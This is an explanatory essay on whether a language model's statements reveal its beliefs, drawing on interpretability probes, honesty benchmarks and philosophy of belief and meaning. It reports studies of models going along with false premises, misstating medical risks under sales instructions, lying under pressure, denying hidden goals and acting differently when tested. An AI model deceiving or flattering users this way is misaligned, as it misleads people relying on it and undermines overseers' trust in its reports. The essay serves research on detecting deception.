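# Inferring a language model's beliefs from what it says when its concepts depend on context

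## From a model's sentence to its belief

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and writes by adding one piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People tend to treat these models' sentences as they treat one another's, as signs of what the speaker believes. Users do this when they ask for advice, and researchers do it when they test a model for honesty, since a lie is a statement that its speaker believes to be false. Philosophers of language and mind are now working alongside researchers who study models' internal workings to determine whether a model's sentence supports any conclusion about its beliefs.

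### The inference

Suppose that a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant about a painkiller that a doctor has prescribed to a patient with weak kidneys, and the assistant replies, "This drug is safe." By that sentence the pharmacist would mean that the drug, at the prescribed dose, is unlikely to do this patient serious harm. To conclude that the model believes the same thing, the pharmacist needs four premises:

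1. The model has beliefs, that is, states that represent the world as being some way and that guide what it says and does.
2. The sentence expresses one of those beliefs, and not a role or a wish to please.
3. The concepts behind the model's words match the pharmacist's. (A concept is whatever in the model plays the part of a word's meaning when it processes or produces that word.)
4. The match holds in this conversation and also in those where someone will rely on the belief.

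Therefore the model believes what the pharmacist would mean by "This drug is safe."

The inference from the model's sentence to its belief does not depend on whether the drug is safe, because a model can sincerely report a false belief or state a truth that it believes to be false. If a premise of the inference fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the inference no longer gives us a reason to accept it.

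Any of the premises can fail while the sentence stays the same. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of stored replies. Such a machine could output "This drug is safe" without representing the drug, the patient or the risk. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally such machines, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This does not settle whether they have beliefs, and philosophers' views range from calling the attribution a category error to accepting it at face value.

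A model that has beliefs may still produce sentences that express none of them. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, contrast a speaker who asserts "It is raining", and so vouches for her own belief, with one who reads the same words off a worksheet and commits herself to nothing about the weather. Likewise, if the pharmacist has asked the model to act out a sales call for staff training, the model says "This drug is safe" as part of the role, without vouching for a belief that the drug is safe.

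A model can also say something because it tends to go along with the user. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests that treated one drug as two, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases, although in the researchers' earlier work the models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 times out of 50 and gave the right reason. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment is a clear example of models saying things that did not reflect knowledge they had. Operators can also apply pressure. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models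 under commercial instructions such as "maximise sales" and found that these could lead frontier models to misstate medical risks. Compliance did not fall as the possible harm rose from minor to life-threatening.

A model can sincerely express a true belief and still give its listener a false one if they use the same word for different concepts. Suppose that training has linked the model's word "safe" to regulatory approval. Most approved drugs do little harm to most patients, so the model's answers might agree with a pharmacist's judgements for months. But the model would also say that an approved painkiller that damages weak kidneys is safe. It would be sincerely expressing its true belief that a regulator has approved the drug, but the pharmacist would wrongly conclude that the drug is low-risk. Only questions about drugs for which approval and low risk diverge can expose the difference.

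Suppose the hospital has tried such cases and found that the model's "safe" follows trial results after all. The drug's manufacturer then puts the same model on its customer line, with standing instructions (a "system prompt") to describe every product on the company's list as safe. There the word may follow company policy instead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that many tests establish what a model believes in one context and then assume it believes the same in another. When they told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity so firmly that they thought its belief about itself had changed.

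An outsider cannot tell from the sentence alone what has happened on the customer line. The model may still believe that the drug harms weak kidneys but write what its instructions require. It may have lost that belief. Or it may now use "safe" to mean "on the list", in which case the sentence contradicts nothing it believes. Further questions would help, because a model that has only changed its use of "safe" should still report the kidney injuries when asked for the trial figures, while one that has lost the belief should deny them. Its actions would also help, since a model that leaves the drug out of a treatment plan has probably not come to believe that the drug is harmless. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's stated belief separately from the action it chooses.

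### Inside the model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, which at this stage is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then adjusts the vectors in turn. The numbers the model computes at one layer for a piece of text are its activations at that layer. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the model can use. The model uses the final layer's output to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the tokens so far. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

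Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the steps. From each token's vector the model computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the surrounding tokens, turns the similarities into weights, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to what was there before. Leaving out some scaling, for a token i:

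new vector of i = old vector of i + sum over tokens j of (weight of j for i × value of j)

A second part of the layer then transforms each vector separately. Grindrod illustrates the effect of context, without measuring it, with the sentence "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday". Here "lion" starts with the same embedding as in a text about the savannah. Attention brings in information from "toy", and the vector might lose whatever corresponds to *ferocious* and *large* and gain whatever corresponds to *soft* and *cuddly*. In models that write from left to right, attention carries information only from earlier words to later ones, so "toy" can alter the vector for "lion", and a system prompt, which comes first, can alter the vector for every later word. When the assistant writes "safe", the vector for that word may carry information from a trial report or a company policy many pages earlier.

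Language models are trained in two stages. The first adjusts the network's weights to predict the next token across trillions of words of text and code. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adapts it, as Millière and Buckner explain, first with examples of good responses to prompts and then with human rankings of its responses, which favour answers that people find helpful, honest and harmless. The sentence "This drug is safe" therefore depends on at least two things, how people write about drugs and which answers earned approval. The second is one reason to worry that the sentence reflects what people like to hear rather than what the model believes.

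To learn what information the activations carry, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted one for factuality in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no"; without the balance, a probe could score well by detecting the word "yes". They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activations at the answer token. On 90% of the questions they fitted a logistic regression, which computes

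p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the vector of activations and p is the estimated probability that the answer is factual. Fitting means adjusting the weights w and the constant b until p is high for factual answers and low for the rest. The remaining 10% of the questions served as a check on answers the probe had not seen. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and when the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call it a truth direction. Such a direction can mislead in a new context: in the same study, some conversations reversed what the probe read.

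A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner use grammar to illustrate how researchers can test whether it does. If a probe can read from the activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers can erase that information and leave the rest intact. If the model then writes verbs that disagree with their subjects, it was relying on the erased information.

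Researchers also look for features, which are interpretable patterns in the activations, such as one that becomes active when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for features as directions across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the property in the world it represents. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. In the pharmacist's case, a researcher might find a pattern that becomes active whenever the model processes "safe" and label it "safety" without having established whether its content is low risk, regulatory approval or a place on the company's list.

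### Context-dependence and interdependence

"Lion" in "toy lion" is an example of context-dependence, where the representation of a concept changes with the surrounding text. Interdependence is the different idea that a concept is determined by its links to other concepts. On this view, the meaning of "safe" depends partly on its links to "dose", "side effect" and "risk". Philosophers call the general form of this view meaning holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, it usually follows from tying a word's meaning to its use, understood as all the beliefs the word helps express or all the inferences it takes part in.

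Word2vec, a small language network from 2013, gives each word a single vector regardless of context, so "lion" has the same vector with or without "toy" beside it. On Grindrod's account, the vector captures the word's meaning only through its distances from other words' vectors, so the meanings depend on each other even though they don't depend on context. The word "here" is roughly the reverse. It refers to a different place whenever the speaker moves, but on the usual account, the rule that it refers to the speaker's location does not change when the speaker revises an opinion about lions.

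Context-dependence makes it doubtful that what the hospital learned about "safe" applies to the customer line. Interdependence raises a doubt even within a single conversation. If the model's beliefs about kidneys and dosage differ enough from the pharmacist's, its concept of safety may differ too, even though no representation has changed. A change in activations alone does not justify either doubt, because the vector for "safe" also carries information about the surrounding words and so differs somewhat in almost every sentence. A concept can keep its content through much of this variation.

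### Honesty testing and oversight

Tests of honesty depend on inferring what a model believes from what it says. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to factual questions when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. For a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", they give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to say something false about the proposition. They then ask about it three times without that pressure and add two indirect questions. They record "no belief" if these answers disagree, and a lie if the answers agree but the statement made under pressure contradicts them. This separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests conflated. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate counts as honest if it states the same figure under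 pressure.

The definition stipulates that models have beliefs, but it does not settle whether a belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Ren and colleagues assumed that it does, and tried to protect that assumption by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence or were plainly fictional. Smith and colleagues doubt that they fully succeeded. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. In its response, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's posture and gaze between lines of dialogue, which looks more like writing fiction than lying to a president.

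The same problem matters more in oversight, because companies now let models act as agents for long stretches and need to know when one misreports what it has done. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models to deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other not. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe on the activations still distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is strong evidence that activations can contain information missing from a model's statements.

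To label such cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to decide when a model believes a statement in a given context. They accept any of three grounds. The context may contain clear evidence for the statement, such as a result returned by a software tool. The model may make the statement once researchers remove an incentive to deny it and change as little else as possible. Or the model may have predicted training text well when doing so required taking the statement to be true.

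On the second ground, researchers would delete the instruction about the company's list from the manufacturer's customer line. If the model then answered that the drug was unsafe for weak kidneys, they would count its earlier sentence as a knowing falsehood. But the instruction may have pressured the model to speak against an unchanged belief, or it may have changed what the model meant by "safe". Deleting it would undo either effect, so the new answer wouldn't show which had happened. Questioning the model on the customer line may not settle this either. Smith and colleagues point out that a model lying in one context may well keep lying when questioned there, so investigators have to reason from what it says in other contexts and assume that its beliefs, and the concepts in them, have stayed the same.

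## What it takes for a language model to believe something

Investigators need an account of what a belief is before they can tell whether a model's belief has stayed the same on the customer line. Philosophers have three main accounts, and investigators would look for different evidence under each.

### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and combines with other states to produce inferences and actions. To find out whether a model believes that the painkiller harms weak kidneys, a representationalist would look for a pattern in the model's activations that represents the harm, then alter the pattern and check whether the model's advice changed.

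Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would, whatever the mechanism. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is a matter of being outgoing, not of having a particular brain state. In the painkiller example, the evidence would be a broad pattern of behaviour: the model warns about kidneys when asked, leaves the drug out of treatment plans, questions a chart that lists it, and infers that a patient with failing kidneys needs something else. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates narrow versions of the account from wide ones, which also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out false. Schwitzgebel holds a wide version, under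 which a system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer, however closely its behaviour matched a believer's.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think that a system has whatever beliefs are part of the best overall explanation of its behaviour. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and goals together (Davidson added the meanings of the speaker's words), because an action is evidence of a belief only if we assume some goal. A model that leaves the painkiller out of a treatment plan may believe that the drug is harmful and aim to protect the patient, or believe that it is expensive and aim to save money. An interpretationist would look for the combination of beliefs and goals that makes the most sense of everything the model does, both at the hospital and on the customer line.

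### What falls short of belief

People could learn a good deal from a language model even if it had no beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a dictionary, which carries information about the world, and tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed, though neither believes anything. It is also possible to represent something without believing it. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't one, but she would be mistaken if she believed it. A belief is defective if it is false, so a representation is a belief only if truth is the standard it has to meet.

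They argue that, by that test, a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs. Its internal states are there to improve its predictions, so they haven't failed if they represent a false but simpler picture of the world that predicts the text better. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states. Input from a camera, or training text that developers have chosen for its truth, might do the same.

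Nor is the probability of the next word a degree of belief. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that a model will complete "Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire" just as readily as it names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon. In both cases the probability measures how likely the words are to come next, and Frodo never existed. To get from such probabilities to a credence, or degree of belief, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, as(p), and all the ways it might dissent, ds(p), and define

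cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that p is "the painkiller is safe for weak kidneys", and the model gives a probability of 0.1 to assenting, 0.3 to dissenting and 0.6 to replies such as "Ask your doctor". Its credence in p is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. The formula ignores evasions but still assumes that the model answers sincerely, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it will not work for a model that can lie. An instruction to sell the drug that made "yes" more likely would raise the calculated credence even if the model's view of the drug had not changed.

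Schwitzgebel sidesteps the question of experience by defining a thinner state, belief\*, which requires only dispositions to behave and the cognitive dispositions that one can spell out in terms of them. A language model has the belief\* that P if, roughly,

- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often outputs P when P bears on something else it is writing;
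- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance about P, or denies what plainly follows from P;
- it commonly draws the plain consequences of P and its other beliefs\* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the models of the time generally lacked beliefs\*, except about common knowledge such as the capital of France. That judgement is now dated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, though it acknowledges that a sceptic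 could accept this and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Four conditions on an internal representation

An economist can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by having her pick one and paying her a dollar if it is true. Researchers can't pay a language model, but they can read and edit its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four conditions for counting a pattern in the activations as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

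Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the pattern be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs should help explain why a model does its tasks well. A pattern meets the condition if a probe classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true, "Penguins can fly" as false, and most other claims on a long list of common knowledge correctly. It fails if the probe does barely better than chance. Claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" cannot go on the list, because there is no settled answer to check against. But on a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe and the ones that are easy to verify online, so an accurate probe may have found one of those properties instead of truth.

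Coherence requires a pattern's readings to be consistent, agree across paraphrases, and extend to combinations of statements. If a pattern marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, in either order. A pattern fails if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing any answers. For example, a pattern should not mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as both even and odd. But coherence is easy to achieve, since the sentences that are true in some imaginary world are also consistent with one another.

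Use requires the model to draw on the pattern when working out what to say, as a person draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to stay dry and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use. Real cases are harder to interpret, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help a deceptive model say false things, just as they would help a truthful model say true ones.

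Uniformity requires that one way of decoding work across subjects. A pattern meets this condition if a probe fitted to statements about cities also separates true from false statements about plants. It fails if truth lies along nearly perpendicular directions for cities and plants, or along the same line with the true and false ends swapped. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition pragmatic. A model might track truth differently in each subject, and so have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not decode those beliefs in subjects they had not already studied. By 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark already had some evidence against uniformity, since the truth directions they found differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

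Context-dependence makes uniformity harder to satisfy than the other conditions, which can hold separately within each context. Suppose researchers fit one probe to the hospital's conversations and another to the customer line's, and each is accurate, coherent and tied to what the model does there. If the probes point in opposite directions, uniformity fails even though the other conditions hold in both places. Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity over subjects, not conversations, but the practical result is the same. Researchers who used the hospital's probe on the customer line would conclude that the model now rejects "this drug harms weak kidneys", when perhaps only the encoding had changed. This is a realistic concern, because Lampinen and colleagues found a factuality probe that reversed.

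With better methods, researchers might still find that a model meets the uniformity condition. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a rule for locating the model's representation of truth for each kind of sentence would count as uniform, even if the location varied. But the rule has to specify the location in advance. If researchers must refit the probe to known truths in every new conversation, they have to assume that the model still believes those truths there, which is part of what they wanted to find out. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, suggesting only that some should perhaps survive new information within a conversation.

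### Representations and dispositions to act

A system could have a pattern that satisfies much of this and still be too disorganised in its behaviour to count as a believer. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they argue that it is an open question whether language models have these.

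They draw five conditions on representation from the philosophical literature and argue that models meet them all. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a powerful enough probe might have learned the rules and reconstructed the board from the moves, Li and colleagues also edited the activations to change what was on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

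Further evidence about structure comes from GPT-3, which could match shades of blue to numerical colour codes after seeing examples for shades of red. This suggests that it had learned how colours are related. As for selection, training retains the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection retains traits that help an organism survive. However, some findings suggest that Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Still, the editing experiment is hard to explain unless the model represents the board in some form.

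The evidence on dispositions is more mixed. Software agents break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise their plans when they fail. A natural explanation is that they have beliefs about the code and want to give users what they asked for. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user supplies the goal, that agents typically begin each session with no memory of the last, and that their behaviour may reflect a patchwork of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. They think instability is potentially the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a question can change what a model does.

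They sketch two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or a single agent may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes.

Either reply would let us keep the claim that the model has beliefs, but would leave the pharmacist with little evidence of what they are. If every conversation has its own agent, the hospital's trials gave evidence about agents that no longer exist, and the customer line has a new one. If there is one agent and it is trying to please, its beliefs may well carry over to the customer line, but what it says is poor evidence of what it believes.

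### Shanahan's doubts

Shanahan has a more basic objection to saying that language models have beliefs. He argues that the bare model only predicts sequences, and that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. An encyclopedia also contains that fact, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia literally believes it. Shanahan separates the bare model from the larger system built around it, such as a chatbot. He allows that a whole system could in principle have beliefs, but only if it could revise them in light of evidence from the world, which the simple chatbots of 2022 could not do.

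Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the point about prediction rests on confusing what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth in some matters along the way. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Othello-GPT supports their reply, since it was trained only to predict moves but came to represent the board. So we can't conclude that a model has no beliefs just because it predicts sequences, though this doesn't show that any model has them.

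Shanahan's argument that belief requires sensitivity to evidence is a better one, but it is weaker against current systems than against those he was writing about. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models adapt to new information within a conversation even though their weights are fixed. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and revises its diagnosis is responding to something outside its training text. Shanahan thought that talk of belief was more compelling for systems that consult outside sources, but warned that they were still very unlike people. One difference is that a model without lasting memory loses the revised diagnosis when the session ends.

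### Starting from behaviour

David Chalmers has proposed inferring attitudes such as belief from a model's internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current internal methods are too fragile for this. They worry, among other things, that a probe tests only for the concept its designer had in mind. Researchers who probed Othello-GPT got very different results when they classified the board by whose turn it was instead of by black and white. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead have detected what experts widely believe.

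Their main objection relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the whole trial on that basis, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and don't change with the practical stakes, but what someone accepts can. An accepted proposition could guide a model's output, appear across subjects and be fairly coherent with others, so it might meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. On the customer line, the model may merely accept that the drug is safe because it has been instructed to proceed that way. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse to detect this or fragmented belief, where a system has different beliefs in different contexts.

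They propose that researchers begin by observing what a model says and does while varying its training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. These tests of behavior should be severe, meaning that a model without the trait in question would almost certainly fail them. Much of this work could go ahead without settling whether models have beliefs at all. They accept the drawback that a result from one context may not hold in another.

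A representationalist could grant that no single probe reading separates belief from acceptance, but reply that varying the evidence and the incentives separately can distinguish them inside the model too. Researchers could raise the sales commission on the painkiller while keeping the medical evidence fixed, then add a report of kidney injuries while keeping the commission fixed, and read the activations each time. A pattern that changed with the report but not with the commission would look like belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition also requires a representation to affect behaviour, so a probe's accuracy alone would not meet their standard.

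The representationalist could add that behaviour is ambiguous too. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished lies from honest denials in transcripts with the same structure. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. They are right that a reading from one context cannot establish a belief, because a belief has to persist when the stakes change. But this does not make behaviour the better starting point, since the behaviour of a model that hides what it believes may be the weaker evidence, even when observed in many contexts.

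### Whether coherence norms apply

Much of this discussion counts contradictions against a model, which assumes that norms of rationality apply to it. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational. These norms don't apply to a toaster, and Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational. They put models trained only on text prediction in the same class, because the training text contradicts itself and a model that learned it faithfully would do so too. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Once post-training rewards truthfulness, however, the model's states have truth as an aim. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so the norm against them then applies.

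For credences, the argument relies on a result by the philosopher James Joyce. The inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If a model has a credence of 0.7 that the drug is safe and 0.6 that it is not, its inaccuracy is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if the drug is safe and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if it is not. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1 as the laws of probability require, would have a lower inaccuracy in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth however the facts turn out, so a system that aims at the truth ought to obey those laws.

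The argument depends on whether post-training gives a model that aim. Shanahan thinks post-training changes little, because the model still predicts likely words, now skewed towards those that raters approve of. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If training rewarded a model for pleasing people, telling two users opposite things might succeed by that standard.

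Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a condition for describing something as a believer at all. On their view, the more a model contradicts itself, the weaker the case for saying it has beliefs, whereas Hofweber and colleagues might call it an irrational believer. Researchers cannot easily settle which description fits by testing existing models, because an inconsistent answer may reflect either a failure of rationality or faithful learning from inconsistent text. To separate the two, they would need to train a model on text whose consistency they control.

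### A claim asserted in one chat and denied in the next

Suppose the model tells the hospital's pharmacist that the painkiller harms weak kidneys, then denies it in a new chat on the customer line, even though that chat includes no good new evidence that the drug is safe. If it had included such evidence, the model could count as having changed its mind for the length of that chat on all three accounts.

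A representationalist would compare the model's internal states behind the two answers. If the model represents the drug as harmful in both chats, and still relies on that representation when it draws up a treatment plan, then it believes the drug is harmful in both, and its denial doesn't express that belief. If the pattern reverses between the chats, the researcher has to find out whether the belief has changed or only its encoding. The weights are the same in both chats, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model would store its standing representations there, while its activations hold the ones it is currently using. The model might therefore have one stored belief that the company's instructions keep it from using, or it might have no settled belief and reach a new verdict each time. It would violate the coherence norm only if it held both beliefs at once.

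A dispositionalist would ask how much of the model's other behaviour fits its denial. Someone who keeps quiet about a friend's hideous new trousers still believes that they are hideous, and an instruction to promote the product may excuse the model's denial in the same way. But if the model treats the drug as harmless in everything it does on the customer line, and as harmful in everything it does at the hospital, it is an in-between case. Moore (2023) describes a similar human case in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, a critique of Schwitzgebel. Ben learns by email that a bridge is closed, complains to his wife and starts planning a new route, but then sets off by the old one. On Schwitzgebel's view, Ben believes in some respects that the bridge is closed and in others does not, and there is no further fact about whether he believes it. The model would likewise have no clear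 belief\* about the drug, because its dispositions changed without new evidence.

An interpretationist would credit the model with whatever beliefs and goals best explain both chats. A simple explanation is that a single agent knows about the kidney injuries and says what its operator wants to hear. If so, the model should act on what it knows when the operator's wishes are not involved. If it does not, two agents with different beliefs may be the better explanation, and then neither has contradicted itself.

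## What a model's sentence expresses

Two chats can contradict each other only if the sentences in them mean something, and some philosophers deny that a language model's sentences do. Their case is easier to judge if we separate four questions that people often confuse. When a model says "This drug is safe", we can ask what the sentence means, whether the model means anything by it, whether the model is asserting it, and what the model would add by saying that it believed it. The same distinctions apply to people. If a tired pharmacist says "milligrams" when she has micrograms in mind, her sentence means one thing in English and she means another by it. If she is reading a label aloud, she isn't asserting anything, whatever the words mean. And if she says "I believe that this drug is safe", she is reporting on herself, so she could be wrong about her belief even if the drug is safe.

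### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the sentence has even a literal meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of that kind.

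Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the premise about meaning with an example of an ambiguous word. A woman called Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a bat used in sport and naturally takes her to mean that. They expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled which of the two words "bat" she used, even though her listeners had good reason to choose the other.

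They then extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and endless conventions could govern them. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, so something about the speaker has to determine which convention applies. It is enough that a thought about a car leads her to use the word "boot", even if she never thinks about conventions. They call this an implicit intention.

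They argue that models lack even implicit intentions. Tokens are not units of meaning, and "bat" starts with the same embedding whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that a model registers that its vectors stand for words. In training, it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. When Sita tells someone which subway train to take, she consults her beliefs about trains and chooses among wordings that express them. A model instead samples from a list of likely tokens, which need not have a meaning in common.

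On this view, the pharmacist's inference fails whatever the model believes, because the model has made no statement for a belief to match. She could still learn from the output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare it to a trail in the sand that an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by reads the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she gets from it ersatz meaning. They think this pretence often leads people to true beliefs when the text comes from a model.

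The point about "bat" is weak, because attention later changes the vector, as it does for "lion" in "toy lion". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training separates two senses of "racket" by pushing some occurrences towards vectors that predict "serve" and "fault" and others towards vectors that predict "din" and "banging". They cite evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that any set of vectors is open to infinitely many interpretations. But the same is true of any pattern of firing neurons. If people's words have meanings anyway, something besides the pattern must connect them to the world, and the same thing may connect a model's words too.

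### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT has intentions, along with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, whether the producer is a chatbot or a person.

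Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. She didn't intend to use the word "rats", but it kept its usual meaning. Similarly, a doctor might text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by accident, when the message was meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, he can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

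On their account, which word a speaker has used depends on which item she selected from her mental dictionary, and that item gets its meaning from a chain of earlier uses going back to whoever coined it. Sita's sentence is about an animal because she selected the animal word, so her case doesn't show that she also needed an intention. A model selects items that it acquired from human text, so its words have their ordinary meanings too. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

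Many words depend on context for part of their meaning. A five-year-old of 130 centimetres is tall for his age but not for a human being, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle which comparison she is making. Stone and Stojnić argue that, at least for pronouns, rules of the language settle the meaning instead. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Most people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even after she explains that she meant Thatcher. If her intention settled who "her" refers to, the sentence should sound fine.

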